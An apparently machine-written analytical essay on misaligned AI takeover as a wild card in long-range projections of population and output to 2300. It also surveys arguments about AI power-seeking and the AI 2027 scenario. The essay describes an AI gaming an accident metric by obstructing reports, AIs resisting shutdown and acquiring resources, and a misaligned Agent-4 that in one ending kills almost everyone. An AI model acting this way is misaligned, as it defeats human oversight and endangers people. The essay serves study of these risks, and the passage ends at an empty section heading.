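# Misaligned AI as a wild card in projections of the next centuries

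## Wild cards, misaligned AI and the long-range future

In futures research, the study of possible, plausible and preferable futures, a wild card is an event that people judge unlikely but that would have very large effects. Common past examples are the 1918 influenza, the Wall Street crash of 1929 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. A possible future example is misaligned AI gaining power, where misaligned AI means artificial intelligence that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. If such systems came to hold effectively all power over the world, humans would no longer decide what happens on Earth, and the size of the human population and the shape of the economy might change drastically.

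Long-range planning rarely accounts for wild cards such as misaligned AI, even when it extends as far as the projections of population and output to 2300 from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, finds that planners and forecasters usually extend existing trends and leave out major disruptions. His examples are long-range forecasts by the US Forest Service, where he works. How much this omission matters depends on the disruption's likelihood and consequences.

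### The wild card as a concept

The term "wild card" comes from card games, in which a wild card turns up rarely and can change the result. By its own account in *Using the future* (2025), the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies was working with the idea by 1990 and brought it to other futurists in 1992, in a joint publication with the consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future. The American futurist John Petersen popularized the term in the later 1990s with his book *Out of the Blue*.

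Petersen's definition is strict. *Wild Cards* (2001), an online adaptation of the book from his think tank, the Arlington Institute, sets four conditions. The event must be global and directly affect the human condition; it must be able to disrupt, for good or ill; it must be beyond the control of any single institution, group or person; and it must move fast. Because of the speed condition, the adaptation excludes the entry of large numbers of women into paid work in the 1950s, which was unexpected and enormous but slow enough for societies to adjust.

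Petersen's conditions are awkward for AI because they count only a quick takeover as a wild card. Misaligned systems might seize power in a week, but they might also acquire it over decades as people hand over one decision after another. Bengston is less strict and allows for wild cards that unfold over long periods. *Wild Cards* (Silva, 2013), a dissertation that surveys 71 articles on the subject, describes a related distinction between abrupt discontinuities, which jolt a society, and gradual ones, in which new rules and practices replace old ones through slow and fast phases. It places only the abrupt kind close to wild cards. Bengston's looser usage makes more sense for a projection that runs to 2300, because a thirty-year transfer of power, though slow for the people living through it, would still be a sharp break in a series three centuries long.

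There is also disagreement about whether a wild card must be "unlikely". The Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen, whose objection Silva reports, keeps speed and vast consequences in the definition but drops low probability. She has a point, because a probability means little without a stated period. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies itself counts pandemics and asteroid impacts as wild cards while holding that both will almost certainly happen again at some time. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year has about a 1 per cent chance of happening within ten years, which most planners would ignore, but about a 24 per cent chance between 2026 and 2300. Bengston cites a Deutsche Bank estimate in which risk accumulates in the same way, with a 33 per cent chance that at least one of four "massive tail risks" would strike within a decade and a 56 per cent chance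 within two.

"Wild card" here describes how people regard an event over the span they normally plan for, whether or not they are right, and people disagree about whether an AI takeover really is improbable. According to the Copenhagen institute, people can imagine a wild card beforehand, even if they prepare badly for it, whereas a black swan, the term that the writer Nassim Taleb made famous, seems unimaginable until it occurs. Novelists and film-makers have imagined machines taking over for generations. If a takeover did happen, "black elephant" might be a better label. Futurists use this slang term for an event that many people predict, others dismiss as unlikely, and everyone afterwards describes as unforeseeable.

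### Weak signals

A weak signal is an early, incomplete sign that a wild card may be coming. The management theorist Igor Ansoff developed the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s, borrowing the metaphor from information theory. According to Silva, Ansoff thought that events pass through stages, from weak signals to strong ones. Ordinary strategic planning works well enough when change is gradual and the signals are strong. When change is sudden, an organisation that waits for a strong signal has little time left to react, so it should begin to prepare while the evidence is still partial.

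Warning signs are hard to distinguish from noise. Bengston's example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. With hindsight there were signs of it, but analysts would have had to pick a handful out of thousands and connect them in time. A failure of imagination made this worse. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a general, wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and his fellow officers refused to play it because they thought such an attack was too improbable to be a proper basis for an exercise.

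Silva cites the foresight researcher Pierre Rossel, who observed that it is fairly natural to work out what signs would precede a particular wild card once someone has postulated it. Inferring a wild card from signs is much harder, because an odd fact without a scenario does not point to any particular event. Anyone who wants to watch for an AI takeover therefore has to describe the takeover first.

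Bengston classifies wild cards by how much warning to expect. Specialists can see those "in plain sight" coming, because similar events have happened before or because early signals point to them, and he recommends monitoring and expert opinion for these. Wild cards "on the horizon" give few or no clear signals, so finding them takes imagination as well as data. Those "over the horizon" can't be detected, which leaves general resilience as perhaps the only defence. AI takeover is hard to place in this scheme because it has no precedent, yet specialists discuss it openly and disagree about whether the signals they already have point towards it.

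### Markley's types

The Ridgway story shows that people can ignore an event that is both possible and important. In 2011 the futurist Oliver Markley accounted for this by adding credibility to probability and impact in the definition of a wild card. In his scheme, experts estimate probability and impact, and credibility is the degree to which important people outside the field take the event seriously. All of his types of wild card have high impact.

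| Type | Probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | High |
| II | High | Low |
| III | High | Disputed |
| IV | High | High |

Type I is the classic wild card, an event that few people deny is possible but most do not expect. Markley was most interested in Type II events, which experts think are probable if present trends continue, but the people who would have to act do not believe them. An event can change type as awareness of it spreads. Climate change had low credibility with the public when scientists first came to think it probable, and later became a matter of open dispute. According to Bengston, Markley proposed finding Type II events by asking experts to name further experts, then asking all of them what each event would disrupt, how probable it is, why outsiders doubt it, and what might persuade them.

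The scheme is useful for AI takeover, but it does not give a single answer because it assumes that experts broadly agree on the probability. Someone who thinks a takeover this century is conceivable but puts the chance at one in a thousand is describing a Type I event. A researcher who puts the chance at one in three is describing a Type II event if legislators dismiss the risk, or a Type III event if they are arguing about it. These people disagree about the probability, and work on credibility will not resolve that disagreement.

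### AI in the lists of wild cards

AI appears in several inventories compiled by futurists. The 2001 adaptation of Petersen's book places it in a group of trends and scientific endeavours that could trigger a wild card, and the entry describes machines that increasingly have the attributes of sentient beings. The book lists separately the wild cards "worth considering": an energy revolution, a global epidemic and a rapid transition in Africa. In *How “Wild Cards” May Reshape Our Future*, Petersen (2009) offered five new wild cards, none of which concerns AI: a worldwide spiritual shift, rapid global cooling, a new energy source comparable to fire, human cloning and confirmed contact with aliens.

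The Copenhagen institute's list of eight possible future wild cards includes "Superhuman AI develops consciousness", a breakthrough in fusion power and a crop disease that starves the world. Bengston's list of seven includes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of human mental tasks. He also treats existential threats, which could end humanity or bring down civilisation, as a special type of wild card, but he does not say that artificial general intelligence is one of them.

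No entry in these lists is about humans losing control of AI. An AI would not need to be conscious to take control of a power grid, and a conscious one could be harmless. General intelligence is a more relevant capability, but its effects depend on the goals of the systems that have it and on how much people let them do. None of the AI entries is rated for probability or impact.

Bengston describes a study of European transport by Aharon Hauptman and colleagues in which experts scored 14 wild cards for impact, the importance of preparing, and likelihood over different periods. The inventories show that futurists have thought of advanced AI as a source of surprises for at least 25 years, but they are not evidence about how likely a takeover is.

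### Misalignment, takeover, disempowerment, extinction

Suppose a firm wants fewer injuries in its warehouse, so it trains an AI system to manage the warehouse and rewards it whenever the number of recorded accidents falls. The system finds that it can lower the number more easily by making accident reports tedious to file than by preventing injuries, so it does that. The system is misaligned because its training rewarded fewer recorded accidents rather than fewer injuries, and it became capable enough to exploit the difference. This can happen without a malfunction or a malicious order. In a warehouse, a manager will probably notice and switch the system off. The worry about advanced AI is that a far more capable system might pursue a similarly unintended goal across the whole economy and be able to prevent anyone from switching it off.

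In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) sketches a future in which a ruthless few rule through robotic armies and propaganda tailored to each individual. This is misuse rather than misalignment, because the AI does what its owners want. He separately considers superintelligent systems that people fail to align with humanity's interests, whose relentless optimisation could make the planet uninhabitable for humans, gradually or rapidly.

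Even within that case, people often confuse three outcomes that affect a projection very differently. An *AI takeover* means that misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world, suddenly or gradually, however people fare afterward. *Disempowerment* means that humans survive but no longer decide what happens to their world. This ranges from ten billion people living in comfort to a few thousand in something like a nature reserve. *Human extinction* is the death of every human.

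An AI takeover would immediately disempower anyone who survived it. Extinction may come at the same time, a century later, or never. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if an asteroid hit Earth or if people used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. Many outcomes are also possible between disempowerment and extinction. A takeover that killed nine people in ten would be the worst disaster in history, but more than 800 million people would still be alive.

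What the AI does with its power can vary independently of what happens to people. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain power plants and chip factories by itself would soon stop working, and industrial activity on Earth would end. One that could maintain them might rapidly expand AI-run factories, power plants and computing, first on Earth and then in space. People might live on in a small part of such an economy. Conceivably, an AI with modest goals would instead keep industry at about its present size. Daily life might then look much as before, but the AI would have the final say.

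Population and output can therefore move in opposite directions after an AI takeover. In the past, a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity could be expected to shrink production too, and long-run models tend to keep the two linked. How long any of these conditions would last depends on whether they reach lock-in, a state in which an important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change.

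### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

The place of a wild card in a statement about the far future depends on what kind of statement it is. A projection works out what follows from stated assumptions. If eight billion people increase by half a per cent a year for a century, there will be about thirteen billion of them. Later events may show that the growth rate was different, but they cannot refute the arithmetic. Here, a baseline projection is one that assumes the wild card does not happen.

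A forecast is a claim about the actual world. The Copenhagen institute defines forecasting as making probabilistic statements about the future from past and present data, and warns against confusing it with projection. "There is an 80 per cent chance that between nine and eleven billion people will be alive in 2100" is a forecast, and a pandemic or an AI takeover in 2060 could count against it. A forecaster therefore has to give the wild card some weight, while someone making a projection may leave it out. A reader who mistakes a baseline projection for a forecast unknowingly sets the probability of the wild card to zero.

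A scenario describes one plausible future among several, usually with no probability attached. Organisations use scenarios to test whether their strategies would survive in the futures described. Wild cards have mostly been explored in this way. One drawback is that discussions of technology can fall into what Avin, borrowing a phrase from the biologist Drew Endy, calls "the half pipe of doom", where all the attention slides to the utopian and dystopian extremes. A vivid story of extinction also gives readers no way to judge how much weight it deserves against milder outcomes, or against a future in which the takeover never happens.

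Few studies have both considered discontinuities and used formal methods such as quantitative data and computer models. Bengston reports that Philip van Notten and colleagues examined 22 scenario studies and found that half considered discontinuities, whether gradual or abrupt. All but one of those relied on group sessions and qualitative information, while the studies that left discontinuities out used more formal methods.

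## How projections to 2300 are made, and why they leave this event out

Most official projections stop at 2100. Climate economists need longer ones because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that a tonne emitted today causes damage for two or three centuries. US agencies put a dollar value on that damage when they write rules for cars and power plants, and the value depends partly on how many people will be alive and how rich they will be. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) provides Resources for the Future's projections of population and income.

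They followed a 2017 recommendation from the US National Academies to combine models fitted to past data with structured interviews of experts. The Academies doubted that such models could capture how much the next few centuries might vary.

### Simulating population

The population figures start from a standard bookkeeping method that the United Nations also uses. Demographers divide a country's people by age and sex, then move everyone forward one step at a time:

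population at the next step = population now + births − deaths + arrivals − departures

The age groups matter because only women of childbearing age have children and old people die at higher rates. A country with many young adults can keep growing for decades after its birth rate falls.

Nobody knows future birth and death rates, so the UN has simulated them since 2015. A computer draws a random but plausible course of fertility and mortality for every country, then calculates and records the resulting population. It typically repeats this one or two thousand times. If 5 per cent of the simulations have fewer than 2.8 billion people in 2300, the projected probability of that outcome is 5 per cent.

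Historical data determine what counts as plausible. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. In pre-industrial societies it was typically between four and eight. After industrialization it fell over several decades or a century to below about 2.1, the rate that keeps a population steady, and then fluctuated without a clear trend. The simulation estimates where each country is in this transition, using other countries' experience as a guide. It treats life expectancy, which has generally risen since 1840, in a similar way.

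Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková extended the simulation from 2100 to 2300 and showed the first results to nine demographers. The panel agreed that the range was too narrow. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval for world fertility in 2300 was 1.66 children per woman, and the panel thought 1.2 was a more plausible lower end. Raftery and Ševčíková therefore let world fertility drift at random. They also simulated migration, which the UN had held at current rates, and limited population density to prevent unrealistically high or low populations in some countries.

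The median projection peaks at slightly over 10 billion people late this century and falls to 7.5 billion by 2300. The populations of Asia, Europe and Latin America peak well before 2100, while those of Africa and North America peak in the following century. The 90 per cent interval for world population in 2300, which leaves out the highest and lowest 5 per cent of simulated histories, runs from 2.8 to 20.5 billion.

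That is a wide range, but a simulated population of 2.8 billion presumably results from generations of small families. The method, as Rennert and colleagues describe it, does not represent a sudden event that kills a large share of humanity.

### Simulating economic growth

The income projections began with a statistical model by the economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson. The model tracks GDP per head, a country's annual output divided by its population. It treats the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a frontier, and each country's income as the frontier plus or minus a gap of its own. Müller, Stock and Watson fitted the model to data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and used it to generate 2,000 possible paths to 2300.

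In 2019 and 2020 the team interviewed ten economists by video for about two hours each. The panel included Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones. Each economist estimated the median and the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles of GDP per head in the OECD for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The 1st percentile is the level that the economist thinks GDP per head has a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling below.

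To decide how much weight to give each economist, the interviewers asked 11 questions whose answers they already knew. They asked, for example, how fast China's economy grew between 1980 and 2017 and how much it cost to start a business in low-income countries in 2018. Economists scored well if they gave narrow ranges that contained the true answer about as often as they said they would. Nine economists took the test, and Rennert and colleagues report that six passed the usual threshold for accuracy, a high share for such panels.

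The panel's combined view is a weighted average. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that economist *i* gives to income being below *x*, and wᵢ is that economist's weight, then the panel's probability is

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Rennert and colleagues kept the statistical model's 2,000 paths but changed how likely each one was, so that the spread of OECD incomes matched a blend of the model and the panel. The panel's weight in that blend rises steadily from zero in 2030 to 100 per cent in 2200 and stays there. They then drew 10,000 pairs of population and income paths and multiplied population by GDP per head in each country to get total output.

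Most of the economists expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. The combined 1st percentile for average growth to 2300 is −0.6 per cent a year, which would reduce income per head to less than a fifth of its 2020 level. The 99th percentile is +4.4 per cent a year, which would raise income per head to about 170,000 times its 2020 level.

### Where extreme events drop out

The growth figures still account for some disasters. When the interviewers asked what would cause low growth, the economists most often named climate change, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises.

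One economist went further and allowed for events that would end civilisation worldwide. Rennert and colleagues excluded this person's answers from the final survey. They explain in a footnote that such events were outside the survey's scope and incompatible with the assumptions of US federal policy analysis, and that the answers "unreasonably distorted the combined distributions toward extreme values". The footnote does not mention AI, so the economist may have been thinking of nuclear war or something else. The interview script, published in an online appendix, contains no instruction to leave such events out, and it encourages participants to add their own causes of high or low growth to the list provided.

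One person could have this effect because the panel's combined probability is a weighted average of its members' probabilities. Suppose ten economists have equal weight, and one sees a 10 per cent chance that civilisation ends before 2300 while the other nine see none. The combined probability is then 1 per cent, which is enough to lower the panel's 1st percentile from slow decline to total collapse, though the median would hardly move.

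Rennert and colleagues also trimmed the statistical model. In a few of its paths, countries shrank by more than 1 per cent a year or grew by more than 5 per cent a year all the way to 2300, which no country has done for nearly that long. They attributed these paths to the model's mathematical form, not to the data, and moved any path that went beyond a set limit back to that limit. For the longest periods, the limits are −0.88 and +5.1 per cent a year. The change affected less than 1 per cent of the values in each tail.

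This trimming was light, since the limits still allow income per head to fall by about 92 per cent or rise about a millionfold by 2300. It could not have removed an AI takeover, because the growth record from 1900 to 2017 contains no such event for a model to learn from.

In the last step, the computer draws population and income independently, so a sharp fall in population is no more likely to come with an economic collapse than with a boom. A catastrophe that hit both would make them fall together, and the projections omit this link. They also calculate total output as population multiplied by output per head, so a world without people would have no output, even if machines were still producing goods.

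Anyone can download the 10,000 simulated futures from the data set that accompanies *The Social Cost of Carbon*. The data set's description covers the countries, years and units but doesn't mention the excluded economist, so people who use the data without reading the paper's footnotes may not know that the projection is conditional.

### Other projections to 2300

Rennert and colleagues knew of only three other detailed attempts to project world population this far. All three use fixed scenarios, with no probabilities.

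| Projection | Method | World population in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future (2021) | Simulation with probabilities | Median 7.5 billion; 98% interval 1.7 to 33.9 billion |
| United Nations (2004) | Several scenarios | 2.3 to 36.4 billion |
| Vallin and Caselli (1997) | Three fertility scenarios | 4.3 to about 9 billion |
| Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013) | Wide range of fertility scenarios | 0 to 86 billion |

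The UN's range is close to the 98 per cent interval from Resources for the Future, despite the different methods and the years between them. Rennert and colleagues suspect that the UN's top figure is partly an artefact of using a fixed scenario, in which fertility is high in every country at once. In reality, lower fertility in some countries would probably offset higher fertility in others.

The 2013 projection includes a case in which the human population falls to zero, but only because of low fertility. That case involves no catastrophe, so planners can't learn anything from it about the risk from AI.

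Climate researchers more often use the shared socioeconomic pathways, five scenarios that support the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Each combines a storyline with figures for population, income and other measures of development. The storylines include a turn to sustainability, rivalry between regions and growth powered by fossil fuels, but none includes AI taking power. The pathways end in 2100, but other researchers have extended them to 2300.

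These pathways have no probabilities attached, and their creators warn against using them as if they did. They also cover the simulation's range unevenly. Two of the five have populations below the simulation's 5th percentile for almost the whole period, and one is at about the 99th percentile in 2300. As a group, they miss much of the simulation's range of slow economic growth.

### Projections that include AI

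Newer work does include AI, mainly as a technology that produces more with less labour. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, simulate the world economy to 2100 in 17 regions. In simplified form, each region's output is

Q = A × K^α × L₁^β₁ × L₂^β₂ × L₃^β₃

where K is capital, the three Ls are low-, middle- and high-skilled labour, and A is overall productivity. The exponents add up to one and give the share of income that goes to capital and to each group of workers.

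Better AI raises capital's share, α. In the United States, this share was 34 per cent in 2017. By 2050 it rises to 37 per cent if recent trends continue, and to 60 per cent in the paper's "transformative" scenario. A region adopts the newer technology only when this would increase its output, so regions with cheap labour wait. In the transformative scenario, China switches in 2042, and sub-Saharan Africa does not switch this century.

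World output in 2100 is then 23 per cent higher than under recent trends, and the US share rises from 14 to 25 per cent. Yet average world growth from 2017 to 2100 rises only from about 2.3 to 2.5 per cent a year. Workers still receive 40 per cent of US income, so this scenario is much milder than transformative AI, which usually means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work without human help. Fertility has a larger effect on world output in 2100. If birth rates follow the UN's low projection, it is 32 per cent below the central case.

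This model does not include loss of human control. It consists of households, firms and governments, and AI affects them only through production. The model takes its population figures from the UN, whose 2024 projection peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, so no AI scenario can change the number of people. Benzell and colleagues also set productivity growth to match projections by Müller, Stock and Watson, so their baseline shares a statistical source with the one from Resources for the Future.

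*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

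The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5 per cent overall. Economists expected 3.5 per cent if AI progress is rapid, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

In Karger and colleagues' summary, the three scenarios specify what AI can do but not whether people still control it. Respondents who feared a takeover could have allowed for it in their general forecasts, which were supposed to take everything into account. But the headline figures are medians and would not show this, because a median barely moves when a few people expect a collapse, or when everybody thinks one is possible but unlikely.

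Karger and colleagues review estimates of AI's effect on economic growth, which vary widely. Work for the OECD in 2025 suggested that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to it. Another 2025 estimate is that AI will raise US GDP by only 3.7 per cent in total by 2075. At the other extreme, a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek allows growth of more than 18 per cent a year while wages collapse. That is far above the 5.1 per cent limit in the projections from Resources for the Future, so those projections leave out an AI-driven boom as well as an AI-driven catastrophe.

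Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They count alignment problems among the constraints that might prevent such growth, although an economy under misaligned AI could also grow very fast.

### Whether the exclusion is justified

Rennert and colleagues had a reasonable case for leaving out misaligned AI, given their purpose. They were valuing the damage from carbon emissions for a government that has to choose between regulations. Knowing that misaligned AI would take over in 2090 would do little to help officials design a limit on power-plant emissions now, although it could affect how much they should value benefits after that date. An analyst comparing two rules may sensibly assume that society continues.

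Combining the answers would also have been a problem. A good guess about Chinese growth or the cost of registering a business is little evidence that someone can judge how likely civilisation is to end, so the performance weights would have been almost meaningless for that question. With only ten people, the bottom of the distribution would have depended on whether the organisers happened to invite one particular economist.

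Lack of data is a weaker reason for leaving the event out. The National Academies recommended interviews because the past is a poor guide to the next three centuries, and from 2200 onward the spread of OECD incomes comes entirely from the panel's judgements. It is hard to accept economists' judgements about income in 2300 while rejecting a judgement about catastrophe because it is only a judgement. The panel's upper tail, with growth averaging 4.4 per cent for nearly three centuries, also lacks a precedent. No country in the historical data that the team used has averaged more than 3 per cent for even one century.

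The best argument for inclusion is that these figures look like forecasts. Rennert and colleagues describe their method as fully probabilistic and call 7.5 billion a "median forecast". Their 98 per cent interval for population in 2300 starts at 1.7 billion, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of a lower population, for any reason. Anyone who puts the chance of human extinction by 2300 above 1 per cent, from AI or anything else, cannot accept that interval as a forecast. If the excluded economist was right about the risk, the extreme values did not distort the results.

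Simply putting the answers back into the average would still be a mistake, because a single distribution would then blend worlds where civilisation continues with worlds where it has ended, and its percentiles would describe neither kind well. It would be clearer to label 7.5 billion as the median for a world in which humans remain in charge, then estimate separately how likely humans are to lose control and what would happen to population and output if they did. For AI, that estimate has to start with how a system could take power from the people who built it.

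## How AI with other goals could come to hold power

People build AI systems, own the computers they run on and can switch them off. Anyone who expects a takeover has to explain why an AI would work against people and how it could overcome these advantages. The usual explanation begins with *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.

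### Intelligence and goals

The first claim, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a final goal being one that the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program gives to each position, the program will search just as deeply for a way to lose.

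Some philosophers think that a truly intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if moral truths exist, because an AI could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever makes those truths motivating. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, for example, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

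The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it can't predict which goals developers will actually produce. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that those goals will be disastrous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier warned of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o, it rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. He thinks language models are much less likely to take an instruction so literally because they learn from an enormous range of human writing.

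Thorstad is right that the idea of a literal-minded machine describes these systems poorly. But his test measures understanding, and Bostrom argues that an AI can understand morality without being moved by it. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is also weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act if it really could take control.

Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. But developers cannot safely train a system on a real opportunity to take over the world, so they would have to trust that its good behaviour in training carried over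 to one.

### Why many goals could lead to power

Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals. He lists five: survival, keeping its present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would calculate more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to acquire computers and resist shutdown, even if it did not value power or survival for their own sake.

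An AI with a small goal might still act on a large scale. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. If it could acquire extra resources without giving up anything it cared about, it could keep acquiring them to check again and again that it had made the right number. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi might also serve people well for years because cooperation was the best way to get what it needed. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

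This argument assumes an AI that plans ahead to achieve goals in the outside world. It also assumes that power is worth the effort of getting it, which isn't always true. Bostrom himself says that an AI among rivals of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile, and that an AI that needs partners may change its own goals so that they can trust it.

Thorstad's main objection is that agents do not always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful and still not take it from humanity. Some misaligned goals, such as valuing green tea slightly too highly, would be harmless. For a takeover, an AI would have to care far too little about human control, or care so much about something else that the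 loss of human control hardly mattered to it.

### Formal work on power-seeking

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the second claim on a mathematical footing. In their model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define its power in state *s* as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onward if it acts as well as possible. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in *s* now, because power concerns the future. Each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below one. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite when γ is close to one.

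Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions. For example, suppose a patient agent can settle in one of three states: switched off, in the left room or in the right room. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways. Two of the six give "switched off" the highest reward, and the other four favour staying on. With nine rooms instead of two, nine-tenths of the arrangements favour staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that plan far ahead would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

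Thorstad attacks this way of counting with a thought experiment. Engineers could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same reasoning, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to solve. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. He adds that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has, so other possible reward functions matter only if training could easily have produced them.

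This seriously weakens the counting argument. It weakens Bostrom's informal argument less, because that argument depends on how useful computers and energy are, not on how anyone labels the states.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines an agent with randomly generated goals that always chooses the option with the highest expected value. He counts the agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over possible outcomes. If one option keeps open everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

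Real choices are rarely so clear, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. Option A lets it rule out any one of them and gives it an equal chance of the other three. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth will prefer A, but one that likes only a single outcome will prefer B. Tarsney shows that no general ranking of options by power can predict the choice in every case like this, so an observer has to know something about the agent's goals.

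Near-absolute power is the exception, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is attractive for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an AI has a good chance of gaining that much power. He expects it to predict much less in a world of many strong rivals, where a bid for power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train the dangerous tendencies out of them.

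### The sudden route

An AI would have its best chance of gaining near-absolute power if it were far ahead of everyone else. In the sudden route, AI gets that far ahead by speeding up AI research. Each system helps build a better successor, which speeds up the research further.

The best-known worked example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

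*AI 2027* measures the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take but excludes the gains from buying more computers, which provide about half of current AI progress. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, about 3 in January 2027 and 10 by mid-2027. This faster research leads to Agent-4, an AI that surpasses human AI researchers.

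At that speed a small lead grows quickly. OpenBrain's competitors start the story three to nine months behind, and with a multiplier of 10 the company makes ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. The acceleration cannot continue indefinitely. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that had been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research ran into diminishing returns.

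In the story, OpenBrain trains its systems to follow a written list of goals and rules. Its staff can observe whether the systems behave accordingly, but they cannot look inside to confirm that the systems have adopted those goals. One of them, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned, and the story then splits into two endings.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain discovers the problem and shuts Agent-4 down. Its later systems do what they are told, which leaves control with a small committee of company executives and government officials, including the US president. In the "race" ending, the company presses on because it fears falling behind China, and the AI later kills almost everyone. One of the story's authors told Lawfare that the conflict between the AIs' goals and their owners' goals becomes truly apparent only after people have put the AIs in charge of everything.

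Although this counts as the sudden route, people give the AI much of its power, so it needs to seize only the rest. Officials and managers keep extending its authority because it is useful and because they believe a rival is doing the same.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author of the story, said that he and his colleagues wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also considered it plausible that progress from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses humans at everything could be up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

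Early in 2026 they graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. That is a good result for a detailed forecast, but the graded predictions cover only the period before the steps that matter most for a takeover. A delay of a few years would also make little difference to a projection that runs to 2300, which depends more on whether the mechanism works at all.

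The original story's assumption of one dominant American firm already looks doubtful. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and offers a new scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. By Tarsney's reasoning, strong rivals would make a bid for total power riskier and less attractive.

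Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, doubt that a balance between several powerful AIs would last. They expect small differences between systems to compound until one may dominate the rest, because a company can copy its best AI onto all its hardware, which is impossible with a skilled human mind. This could happen, but only if rivals cannot catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods. Growiec and Prettner also think that a lasting balance would be bad for people.

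### The gradual route

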